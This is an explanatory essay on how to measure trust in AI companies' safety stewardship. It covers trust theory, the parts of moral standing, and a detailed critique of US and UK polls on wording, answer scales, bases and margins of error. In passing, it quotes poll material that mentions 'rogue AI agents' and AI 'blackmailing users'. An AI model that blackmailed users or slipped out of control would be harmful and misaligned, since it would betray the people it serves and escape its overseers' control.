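# Measuring public and expert trust in AI companies' safety stewardship

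## What trust, trustworthiness and moral standing mean here

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build systems that some of their own leaders think could endanger humanity. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The same companies make many of the decisions about how to handle that danger, including which tests a model must pass and when to hold it back. To that extent they practise self-regulation, meaning that they set and enforce their own safety rules without a binding outside authority. Outsiders therefore have to take the companies' safety stewardship (their care for other people's safety in how they develop, release and govern AI systems) largely on trust.

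Researchers study trust in AI companies' handling of safety with surveys and scorecards. Surveys record whether the public or experts in the field believe that the companies will be careful. In published scorecards, graders compare companies on a list of safety practices, or indicators. Before choosing between these methods, a researcher has to decide which of three things to measure: whether people trust a company, whether the company deserves that trust, or whether its word on safety carries moral weight with other people. Everyday talk about "trust in AI companies" mixes the three.

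### Who trusts whom to do what

Philosophers mostly treat trust as a three-part relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the political theorist Russell Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X", and adds that people rarely trust anyone completely. A software engineer may, without contradiction, trust OpenAI to ship a coding tool that works and distrust it to delay a profitable model for three months after a bad safety test result. If a survey question names only the company, respondents have to supply their own X, and two people who give the same answer may be thinking of different things, one of a chatbot's accuracy and the other of human survival.

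*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a well-known paper in management research, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Surveys can measure the expectation more easily than the willingness, so a slightly narrower definition is more useful for measuring trust in companies: trust is a person's belief that a given company will do a given thing, when the person cannot check or compel it.

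Under that definition, neither cooperation nor predictability is enough to show trust. Mayer and his co-authors give the example of an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any foul play. People may likewise use a chatbot every day because their employer pays for it, so user numbers are poor evidence of trust. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, but nobody brings that boss bad news. A company that could be counted on to release every model on schedule, whatever the tests found, would be predictable in much the same way.

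Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three perceived qualities of the trusted party:

- Ability is the set of skills that lets the party get things done in a particular domain. It does not carry over automatically: a brilliant analyst may be hopeless with an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the party seems to want to do the truster good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive".
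- Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. People judge it from past consistency, from what others report, and from whether actions match words. A firm devoted to profit at all costs would have principles of a sort, but it would lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects them.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. The engineer in the example above has no doubts about OpenAI's ability but doubts its benevolence or integrity, and better products would not remove those doubts.

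The model's fourth input is the truster's propensity to trust, a fairly stable readiness to trust people in general that varies with personality, experience and culture. This matters a good deal when comparing survey results, because differences in propensity may lead people in one country to report more trust in AI companies than people in another, even if the companies behaved identically in both.

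Mayer and his co-authors also expected integrity to matter most at the start of a relationship, when the truster knows the other party mainly by reputation, and benevolence to matter more as the two deal with each other directly. Hardly anyone outside the industry deals directly with a lab's safety staff, so public trust might depend heavily on news about kept or broken promises. This is a guess, because the model describes trust between two specific parties in an organisational setting, not between a public and a corporation.

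### Reliance, and trust that is well placed

In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance. Customers may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves, but they trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on some good will, a wish that customers should come to no harm. Only someone who trusted can be betrayed when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours merely relied on his regular habits as a clock, so they would have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

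Many people expect an AI company to be careful because a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. On Baier's account, they are relying on the company rather than trusting it, which may be quite sensible. But such reliance is only as good as the incentive behind it, and the difficult case for safety stewardship is when caution costs money and nobody outside the company would notice its absence. Baier allows that a shopkeeper's good will, too, may last only while it does not get in the way of higher profits.

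Hardin thought self-interest, rather than good will, could be enough for trustworthiness, because trustworthy people want to keep the relationship going and so make the truster's interests part of their own. Critics give the example of an employer who treats women on the staff well only because he wants them around to fantasise about. He is dependable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Baier's view that trust is reliance on good will also faces objections. People trust strangers without assuming good will, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim.

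Researchers do not need to settle this dispute to measure trust. The simplest course is to define trustworthiness narrowly, so that a company deserves trust if it is in fact able and willing to do what it is trusted to do. Its motives can then be assessed separately, under moral standing.

Even in this thin sense, trust is a fact about the respondent, while trustworthiness is a fact about the company. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on trust and audit, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that public debate keeps inferring one from the other. Her example of the usual poll is a 2007 Ipsos MORI survey in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures describe attitudes to a type of person, and those attitudes do not always follow the evidence. For example, investors trusted Bernard Madoff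 with billions, and some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and risked measles instead.

O'Neill concludes in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." The aim should be to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy. So we cannot tell whether a fall in polled trust in AI companies is good or bad without knowing whether the companies deserved the earlier level of trust. A rise after a successful advertising campaign might well leave the public worse off.

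Trustworthiness is much harder to measure because, as O'Neill argues, untrustworthy people have to hide the fact, and better polling cannot change that. Outsiders must rely on indirect evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. Audits, league tables and safety scorecards exist partly to provide it. O'Neill would judge any of them by whether it pushes the people under scrutiny to behave better and whether it gives non-experts evidence they can use in deciding whom to trust. She thinks many systems fail at one or both, sometimes because staff start "watching the boxes and not the patient". She also notes that public trust in Britain and elsewhere generally declined over the same decades in which accountability grew stricter, so a company that scores well should not expect trust to follow.

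### Moral standing and its five parts

A company has moral standing when others accept that it speaks and acts on safety in good faith, and so give its views more weight than its power or expertise alone would justify. Companies often want governments and the public to listen to them about what is dangerous and what should be done, as well as to believe them about a particular product.

Research on international politics uses a closely related idea. In *The emergence of private authority in the international system*, Hall and Biersteker define authority as power that others accept as legitimate without coercion. They distinguish market authority, which they associate with firms, from moral authority, which they associate with religious movements and non-governmental organisations. An AI company that presents itself as a guardian of humanity is asking for moral authority, which people more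 often grant to charities or churches.

Companies make this claim in several ways, most visibly by stating a safety mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US regulator before first selling shares to the public, states that the company's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's legal form requires it to balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Companies also issue warnings. In the same filing, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence of candour, because a company that leaves a risk out of its prospectus may face lawsuits later.

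Calls for regulation are harder to interpret. A company that asks for industry-wide rules is offering to accept a check on itself, but it may also be seeking rules that suit it or putting off a step it could take alone. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will adopt the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if its rivals do too.

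To measure moral standing, one has to break it into parts that leave some observable trace. Five seem to be needed:

1. Competence: the company can do what it says about safety, such as finding a dangerous capability before release. Test results and incident records bear on this.
2. Sincerity: its leaders believe what they say about risk. Nobody can observe belief directly, but one can compare public statements with internal documents and with what the company tells lawmakers in private.
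3. Independence from self-interest: the company keeps to its position on safety when doing so is expensive. The best evidence is an occasion when it paid the price.
4. Agreement between word and deed: the company keeps its commitments, and does not rewrite them when they start to bind.
5. An accepted right to speak for others' safety: the people who would bear the risk, or those who represent them, agree that the company may speak on their behalf.

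Competence, independence and agreement between word and deed roughly follow Mayer's ability, benevolence and integrity. Sincerity has a precedent in older persuasion research, where speakers were judged by their motive to lie. The fifth part is about permission. In Baier's example, a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention, because nobody entrusted the babysitter with the décor.

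A dispute from November 2026 illustrates these parts. The Center for AI Safety, a US research and advocacy organisation, led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter published the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public. *AISN #86*, the centre's own newsletter, reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories question Anthropic's sincerity by accusing it of using safety branding to court investors, and its independence by accusing it of lobbying for self-serving regulation. They also say that it quietly weakened its safety pledges, which is a charge that its deeds don't match its words. They reject its attempt to "amass power in the name of the greater good", which is the babysitter's offence on a larger scale. They don't dispute its competence, since their accusation that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first would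 have little force if they thought it incapable of doing so.

The letter is good evidence that Anthropic lacks moral standing with the signatories, who range from the founder of the campaign PauseAI to the prominent accelerationist Guillaume Verdon. But signatories select themselves, and a letter does not record the views of people who disagree with it.

Some evidence also favors Anthropic. Nolan recounts how the company refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, after a lower court had largely sided with the company. A refusal with these consequences is stronger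 evidence of independence than a mission statement. But it concerns what customers may do with the models, so someone could fully accept this evidence and still doubt that Anthropic would slow its own research.

Formal arrangements can also be read in more than one way. Anthropic has a trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees have general authority to elect a majority of its board, which looks like a safeguard against self-interest. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

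Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 no longer included the word "safely". The statement has some legal weight because the US tax authority can use it to judge whether a non-profit is keeping to its mission (Willison, 2026). An observer would have to establish separately whether OpenAI's conduct also changed.

### Judging an instrument

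Measuring trust, trustworthiness or moral standing requires two concepts from measurement theory, validity and reliability. Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is said to measure. O'Neill gives the example of a school league table that counts exam passes above a certain grade. The table treats passes in all subjects as equal, which few people believe they are, so a school can climb it without teaching any better. Reliability is the degree to which an instrument gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement or another judge makes it. If two graders read the same company document and one awards a B and the other a D, the grade has low reliability. A measure can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high.

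Those graders will often assess a safety framework, in which a company says how it will identify and manage severe risks from its models. For instance, a framework might say that if tests show a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release the model until specified safeguards are working. Under self-regulation, these frameworks are the closest thing to a rulebook. They are easy to grade because they are public, but a grader who reads only the framework can't tell whether the company does what it promised.

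The table lists the main instruments. Scorecards include the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, and ratings from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch.

| Instrument | Who judges | What they judge | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public polls | Members of the public | Whether they trust a company, or the industry, to act safely | News, reputation and their own use of the products |
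| Expert surveys | AI researchers and other specialists | Whether a company's conduct and intentions deserve confidence | Professional knowledge, sometimes including contact with the company |
| Scorecards | A panel of experts or the staff of a rating organisation | A company's practices, one indicator at a time | Safety frameworks, other published documents and reported conduct |

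## How to ask the public whether it trusts AI companies

Polls on trust in AI companies produce very different headline figures. In July 2023, YouGov questioned 1,001 voters online for the first survey by the AI Policy Institute, a new US think tank (*Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI*, 2023). Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported in August that 82% of them did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share with little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies at 74% in September. Ludwig (2026), in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, reports that 33% of adults told Pew in November that they had confidence in tech leaders, the lowest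 figure for any group the survey asked about.

The pollsters asked four different questions, so the differences between their results may not reflect changes in public opinion. On a chart, distrust would seem to fall from 82% to 59%, jump to 74% and then slip back to about 67%.

| Poll | Whom it was about | Trusted to do what | Answers on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023, voters | Tech company executives | Self-regulate the AI industry | Agreement or disagreement that they "can't be trusted" to do so | 82% agree |
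| Pew Research Center, February 2026, adults | "U.S. companies" | "develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | A great deal of confidence, quite a bit, some, not too much, none, not sure | 2%, 6%, 25%, 38%, 21%, 6% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, adults | Leaders of AI companies | Nothing in particular | A lot of trust, some, not so much, none at all | 3%, 21%, 29%, 45% |
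| Ludwig, on Pew's November 2026 survey of adults | Tech leaders | Act in the public's best interests | Probably four levels of confidence | 33% confident |

To measure a change, a pollster has to repeat a question in the same words and with the same kind of sample. Pew had already asked its February question in August 2024. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 1,300 adults a core set of AI questions in early 2026, and asked a similar number the same questions that summer.

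### Naming the company and the task

"Tech leaders" is a broad group, and many respondents probably think of its most famous members. In a January 2026 poll for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of the big technology companies, 44% of respondents had no opinion of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but only 18% had no opinion of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Nearly half viewed Zuckerberg unfavourably, compared with 30% for Altman. Answers to a question about tech leaders may therefore partly reflect what people think of Facebook.

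Pew's February wording is also imprecise about which companies it means. "U.S. companies" that "develop and use" AI include an insurer that uses it to assess claims, and a respondent could answer "none" with only that insurer in mind. Naming a single developer would solve this, but many people won't know the name. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of US adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Anthropic's Claude.

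The task named in the question matters just as much. In the same Verasight survey, 45% agreed that they trusted AI tools to give them accurate information, but we can infer little from this about whether they expect the tools' makers to hold back a dangerous model.

Many questions don't specify what AI companies or their leaders are being trusted to do. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), a one-question American poll from November, uses the words "in general", which leave respondents to choose their own standard. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) relies on a hardly more specific question about whether people trust each AI brand "to do the right thing". YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a British question from September, is much closer to safety stewardship. It covers confidence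 in AI companies "to be able to control their models" and to prevent hackers from using them to get at confidential data. But even this wording is mostly about ability, so someone who thinks the companies could control their models but won't spend the money has no obvious answer.

AIPI asked about yet another task, self-regulation. A passenger may trust an airline's engineers and still want a government inspector to check the aircraft. Similarly, some of the 82% may think AI executives are careful but should not regulate themselves. The figure therefore measures opposition to self-regulation at least as much as distrust.

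To measure trust in safety stewardship, a researcher could name both the company and an action that would cost it money, as in "How much confidence, if any, do you have in OpenAI to delay a product if its own tests find a serious danger?" Many respondents would have no idea, so the answer options should include "Don't know."

### Answer scales

Pew's five levels of confidence have "some" in the middle. The share of adults with confidence in companies is 8% if we count only the levels above "some", and 33% if we include it. Both figures are accurate. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew's report on the survey, avoids this ambiguity by giving the total for the two lowest levels, which is the source of the 59% figure.

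Quinnipiac offered four levels of trust with no midpoint, so "some" counts as trust, and its headline split was 24% trusting to 74% distrusting. Counting "some" as trust in Pew's poll as well gives 33% to 59%. The remaining gap could partly reflect differences in wording and timing, since Quinnipiac asked about leaders instead of companies and polled seven months later, after what its release calls "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Trust may also have fallen between the two polls, but they aren't enough to establish that.

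Pew's November figure for tech leaders is 33%, coincidentally the same as the share with at least some confidence in companies in February, but the two may not be comparable. Pew Research Center's *Majority of U.S. adults say they have low confidence in journalists* used a similar question about acting in the public's interests, with the answers "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "no confidence at all". If Pew used this scale for tech leaders too, the November 33% consists of people with at least "a fair amount" of confidence, and "some" was not an option.

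The order of the answers can also affect which ones people choose. People who read a list tend to favour options near the top, while people who hear one over the telephone tend to favour the last. In February Pew dealt with this by showing some respondents the scale from "a great deal" down and others from "none" up, with "not sure" always last.

### People who have no opinion

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government were in a public dispute about the safety of a new model. Verasight, a survey company, asked people which they would trust more to judge the model's safety if forced to choose. In response, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% chose "I'm not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion."

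Anyone using these numbers should check their base, the group of people they are percentages of. Verasight's results list 1,690 respondents for this question, which is the whole sample, and the three answers add up to 100%. So 14% of all adults chose Anthropic. Verasight's later summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), wrongly gives the 30% and 14% as shares "among the rest", after setting aside the undecided. If that were right, the two figures alone would add up to 100%.

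The true share among people who picked a side is easy to work out:

14 ÷ (14 + 30) = 14 ÷ 44 ≈ 32%

The government's share rises to 68% in the same way. Anthropic's supporters could therefore report that about a third of Americans with an opinion trust the company over the government, while its critics could report that only one American in seven does. The government leads by about two to one either way. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) uses that ratio as a heading, which is correct but leaves out the most common answer, undecided. It is better to report the 14% together with the 56% who were undecided. The 32% would describe the whole public only if the undecided split like everyone else after hearing about the dispute, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

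Journalists sometimes mistakenly count undecided respondents as having taken a side. Tech Newsday's *Public calls for AI regulation in new survey* (2023) reported that 18% of respondents in the AIPI poll would trust tech leaders to control AI, apparently by subtracting the 82% who would not from 100%. The actual figure was 13%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*. The remaining 5% or so took neither side.

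If a pollster does not offer "not sure", many of these people will still answer. They form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind, such as a recent headline, their feelings about big business or a phrase in the question. Their answers may reflect a real mood, but they are likely to change with the wording, which makes the measurement less reliable. In Verasight's own survey, 35% said they were not sure who should generally have the final say in safety disputes. The survey's questions on specific regulations offered only support and opposition, and 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems. That majority is too large to be an artefact of the missing option, but some of the 89% had probably never considered the matter.

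A generous opt-out also has a drawback. "I'm not familiar enough with the situation" is a respectable answer, so it may attract people who lean one way but would rather not think about it. Only 6% chose Pew's plain "not sure" when asked about companies in general. Part of the difference between the two surveys must come from the subject, since a particular dispute is harder to judge than an industry, so we can't tell from them how much the phrasing contributed.

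### Agreement bias and question order

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, because agreeing is polite or takes less effort. This is called agreement bias. AIPI's statement was that tech executives "can't be trusted", so the bias would have increased the recorded distrust.

Within days, Ipsos polled people on a statement worded in the opposite direction. *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards*, a poll of 1,000 adults on 24 July 2023, reported that 48% agreed that they trusted tech companies to uphold their commitment to developing AI responsibly, and 42% disagreed. If the two statements had been exact opposites and the same people had answered both, at least 30% would have had to agree with both, since 82% and 48% add to 130%.

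A respondent could consistently agree with both statements, expecting a company to keep a promise but not wanting it to write its own rules, so agreement bias probably doesn't explain all of the overlap. Still, anyone who quotes the 82% should know that a pollster found a plurality on the other side in the same month.

Agree-or-disagree questions also drew larger majorities in the AI Policy Institute's more recent *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with each of three statements about keeping AI under human control, while eight questions about federal oversight, which used other formats, produced majorities of 59% to 78%. The subject may explain much of the gap, since an "off switch" for powerful AI is easy to like. A pollster can test whether the format matters by giving half the sample the reverse statement, or can avoid the problem by making respondents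 choose between two positions, each with a reason attached.

Forced-choice questions also need careful reading, because they measure a preference between the options offered. In the same AIPI survey, 57% of respondents would ban local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules. Support for the same ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safety requirements and other guardrails. Quoting either figure as "support for a ban" without mentioning the alternative would be misleading.

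Earlier questions can influence later ones by putting a subject in people's minds. By the time Verasight's respondents reached the question about Anthropic, they had rated their concern about biological weapons, attacks on hospitals and AI that humans can't shut down. The question immediately before it was about why AI companies propose regulations for their own industry:

- 43% chose the view that the proposals mainly benefit the companies, "by shaping regulations in ways that favor established players and block competition".
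- 9% chose the view that they mainly protect the public, and that the companies are genuinely trying to prevent harm.
- 15% thought both motives counted equally.
- 33% were not sure or didn't have enough information.

This is one of the few poll questions that bear on the companies' sincerity, and therefore on their moral standing as well as on trust in them. The result is clearly bad for the companies, but the question was about AI companies as a group and mentioned no actual proposal. The first answer also included a theory of how regulation can serve established firms, which some respondents may have found persuasive only because they had just read it. Respondents who were then asked about Anthropic had just seen this theory, which could have reduced support for the company. Any such effect can't be measured because everyone seems to have received the questions in the same order. Pew,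 by contrast, randomised the order of its questions about companies and the government.

Loaded examples make the problem worse. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) is a poll for a progressive advocacy group. Its results begin with a question on whether AI could be dangerous, "for instance" by developing nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. The next question is whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe. If respondents saw the questions in that order, many will have answered the second with blackmail and nuclear weapons in mind.

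### Samples and margins of error

Some of these polls cover all adults and others only voters, who differ from other adults in age and education. The polls differ more in how they recruit people. Pew uses a probability panel, whose members it invites at random. Quinnipiac's interviewers call random telephone numbers. AIPI's 2026 survey used opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys online. Verasight combines random invitations by post and text message with online recruitment.

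Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others until the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age and education. This corrects only for the characteristics they weight by. People who volunteer for online surveys may well be more at ease with technology than their neighbours of the same age and education, which could matter a lot in a poll about AI.

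For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual margin of error (at 95% confidence) is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the share giving a certain answer. The margin is largest when *p* is one half, and pollsters normally quote that case. In percentage points it comes to 98 ÷ √*n*. For Verasight's 1,690 respondents, this gives 98 ÷ 41.1, or about 2.4 points. But Verasight states a margin of 2.8.

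The gap comes from weighting. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people and only 100 of them are under 30, although this group makes up 20% of the population. To correct for this, the pollster counts each young respondent as two people and everyone else as 0.89 of a person. The result no longer leans towards the views of older people, but a fifth of it now depends on 100 interviews, and anything unusual about those 100 people counts double. A standard formula divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 900, so the poll is only as precise as an unweighted random sample of 900 people.

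Reversing the calculation for Verasight's margin of 2.8 points gives an effective sample of (98 ÷ 2.8)², or about 1,200 people. The ratio of the actual sample to the effective sample, roughly 1.4, is called the design effect. Readers can calculate it for any poll that publishes its sample size and margin. The table includes an earlier telephone survey, from May, by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

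| Poll | Sample | Simple margin | Stated margin | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3,800 |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1,200 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, May 2026 | 1,316 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 830 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 540 |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 880 |
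| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2,000 |

Demand Progress reports a smaller margin of error than Verasight, but its figure is exactly what the simple formula gives, so it doesn't account for weighting. AIPI's 2026 margin looks poor partly because the institute was more candid. Any margin of error for an opt-in panel is an approximation, since the formula assumes random selection.

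The margin of error grows as the number of respondents shrinks. The 32% for Anthropic is based on the roughly 740 people who took a position, so its margin is about four points. If two separate samples have the same margin, the margin for the difference between their results is about 1.4 times as large.

In an experiment, Verasight told a random half of its respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and told the other half only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with the name and 69% without it. Random assignment is the right way to measure an effect of wording because the groups otherwise differ only by chance. But with about 845 people in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of five points or slightly more, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that the name affected support among adults as a whole.

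### Who pays for the poll

Several of these sponsors want particular policies. AIPI said at its launch that it would advocate "guardrails and oversight" for AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies and campaigns on AI risk, commissioned a survey in which just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. A sponsor can influence the result without falsifying anything, because it decides what to ask, which answers to publicise and how long to keep using them. AIPI's home page, for example, repeats the 82% from 2023 in the present tense without a date.

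In its 2026 report, AIPI defends its results by pointing out that respondents favoured oversight under all eight of its framings, by at least 5 to 2. It also had YouGov repeat a set of its questions in 2023, and the results closely matched its own. The match is good evidence that AIPI's panels are no more unusual than YouGov's, but it doesn't rule out biased wording, because YouGov used identical questions. The eight framings are better evidence against biased wording, though AIPI wrote all of them.

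A stronger defence is that sponsors with different interests get similar majorities. Pew, which takes no side on AI policy, found that 59% had little or no confidence in companies. Anthropic presumably wanted a better result, but its own survey of the American public found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reviewed many surveys in *What does the public think about AI* and described trust in self-governance by tech companies as "low to middling".

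This agreement makes it unlikely that advocacy groups manufactured the public's distrust. We can be fairly confident that most Americans don't much trust AI companies to police themselves. The size of the majority is far less certain, and the Ipsos result suggests that a question about keeping promises can produce a nearly even split.

### A checklist for headline figures

1. Find the exact wording. Pollsters often publish it in a document called the "toplines", which lists each question with its results.
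2. Fill in "A trusts B to do X" from the question, and see whether the headline has the same B and X.
3. Look at every answer on offer and work out which ones the headline adds together. Pay particular attention to "some".
4. Identify the base. Add up the percentages, including "not sure", and never get the trusting share by subtracting the distrusting share from 100.
5. If the question asked for agreement with a statement, look for a poll that used the opposite statement. If it was a forced choice, quote both options.
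6. Read the questions that came before it, and check whether the pollster randomised their order.
7. Check whether the sample covers adults or voters, and whether they were selected at random or volunteered. Then compare the stated margin with 98 ÷ √*n*. If the two are equal and the pollster weighted the data, the true margin is larger.
8. Find out who paid, and look for a similar question from a sponsor with a different interest.
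9. Accept a claim that trust has risen or fallen only if the wording, the answers and the type of sample stayed the same, and the change is larger than the margin for a difference.

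## How public trust compares across institutions, countries and companies

In February 2026, 59% of American adults told Pew that they had little or no confidence in companies on AI. Some of them would probably say the same about banks or newspapers, so the figure mixes opinions of AI companies with opinions of large institutions in general. Researchers usually address this by asking the same people about something else on the same scale and looking at the difference. A general tendency to trust or distrust affects both answers in the same direction, so it largely cancels out.

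### Companies and governments

Gottfried and colleagues also report that 67% of adults in the Pew survey had little or no confidence in the government to regulate the use of AI effectively, eight points more than for companies. With over 5,000 respondents, that gap is too large to be due to chance. It was about the same among Democrats (74% for the government and 65% for companies) and Republicans (61% and 53%), although both parties' views of the government have changed considerably since 2024.

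Pew asked about confidence in companies to develop and use AI "responsibly" and in the government to regulate it "effectively". Because these are different tasks, the two percentages don't show that Americans would rather leave AI to the companies. A respondent might expect Congress to mean well but fail, and companies to be very capable but careless. The percentages add up to 126, so at least 26% of adults lack confidence in both companies and the government, and the true share is probably much higher.

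Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* comes closer to a like-for-like comparison because it measures trust in each institution to use AI responsibly. It reports net trust, the share of people who trust an institution minus the share who distrust it. AI companies scored −14, ahead of large tech companies (−18), news organisations (−22), social media (−23) and Hollywood (−27). The federal government also scored below AI companies. Americans gave positive scores only to themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5).

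AI companies rate fairly well among institutions that are not widely trusted. But using AI responsibly can mean different things for different institutions. A newspaper uses AI responsibly if it checks a chatbot's text before printing it, which has little in common with an AI company withholding a dangerous model.

### Who should oversee AI

Polls on who should be in charge of AI don't give much support to either side of the debate over regulation. Campaigners for regulation may infer from distrust of companies that people want the government to control AI, while company lobbyists can reply that people trust the government even less.

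Four American polls are relevant here. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports a survey of 1,001 registered voters. *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* describes an opt-in online survey of 1,000 adults by Just Capital, an organisation that rates how companies behave. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* covers a poll of 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 by the broadcaster CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll drawn from a probability panel.

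| Poll | Government | Industry | Independent or mixed | No regulation, or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | States 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% | Tech industry itself 28% | None reported | No regulation, about 10% |
| Just Capital, August 2026 | Agency like the FDA, which approves medicines, 23% | Coalition of AI leaders 18%, international board of industry experts 13% | Industry association overseen by Congress 11% | Not sure 20% |
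| CNBC and Generation Lab, August 2026 (TechRadar) | Federal government 40% | None reported | Independent expert body 36% | No regulation 8% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Federal government 52%, states 15% | Not offered | Not offered | Not sure 33% |

The tech industry came first in the Fox News poll, so a company could truthfully claim that self-regulation was the voters' most popular choice. But the pollsters had divided the government into three options, which together drew 61%. Just Capital divided the industry instead. There a federal agency came first, even though 42% picked one of the three bodies made up of industry leaders or experts. In both polls the winner owed its place partly to how the pollster had cut up the alternatives. (Just Capital's summary attributes the 23% and 13% to daily AI users, but this looks like a labelling mistake, because it also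 gives the 18% beside them as the figure for all adults.)

People who want the industry to oversee itself do not necessarily trust it. Fox News found that women and younger voters leaned towards letting the tech industry monitor itself, but they were also more likely than men and older voters to want slow, careful development. In Just Capital's survey, 29% of daily AI users chose the industry coalition, compared with 18% of all adults, yet 78% of them wanted to pause or slow development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. Perhaps they doubt the industry's motives but think that nobody else understands the technology well enough to check it.

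### Wanting rules without trusting the rule-makers

Many Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, even though they doubt its ability to do so. Pew found that 67% lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Around the same time, 65% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little, and only 8% that it had done too much. If both surveys are accurate, at least 32% of Americans lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and also think it has done too little.

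*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports on a British survey of 2,911 adults, which YouGov conducted in December 2025 for the research group Diffusion. Asked to choose between two statements, 85% of respondents agreed more with one calling for "strong laws to force companies to make AI safe and secure", while 10% preferred one that favoured trusting companies to innovate responsibly without more rules. Yet 80% did not trust the UK government to be able to control AI, including 48% who did not trust it at all. At least 65% of respondents must therefore have wanted strong laws while not trusting the government to be able to control AI.

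These views are compatible, just as someone can want a speed limit and also think the police catch too few drivers. A law also limits what later ministers can do, and courts or a regulator can apply it without asking them.

Stone's explanation is that people think the government is competent enough to act but fear that the industry has too much influence over its leaders. The first part is doubtful, because the survey question was about the government's ability and most people answered very negatively. The second part has better support. TechRound reports polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British AI and society research institute, in which 84% feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. In the same research, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Such a regulator would appeal both to people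 who distrust the companies and to people who think ministers are too close to them.

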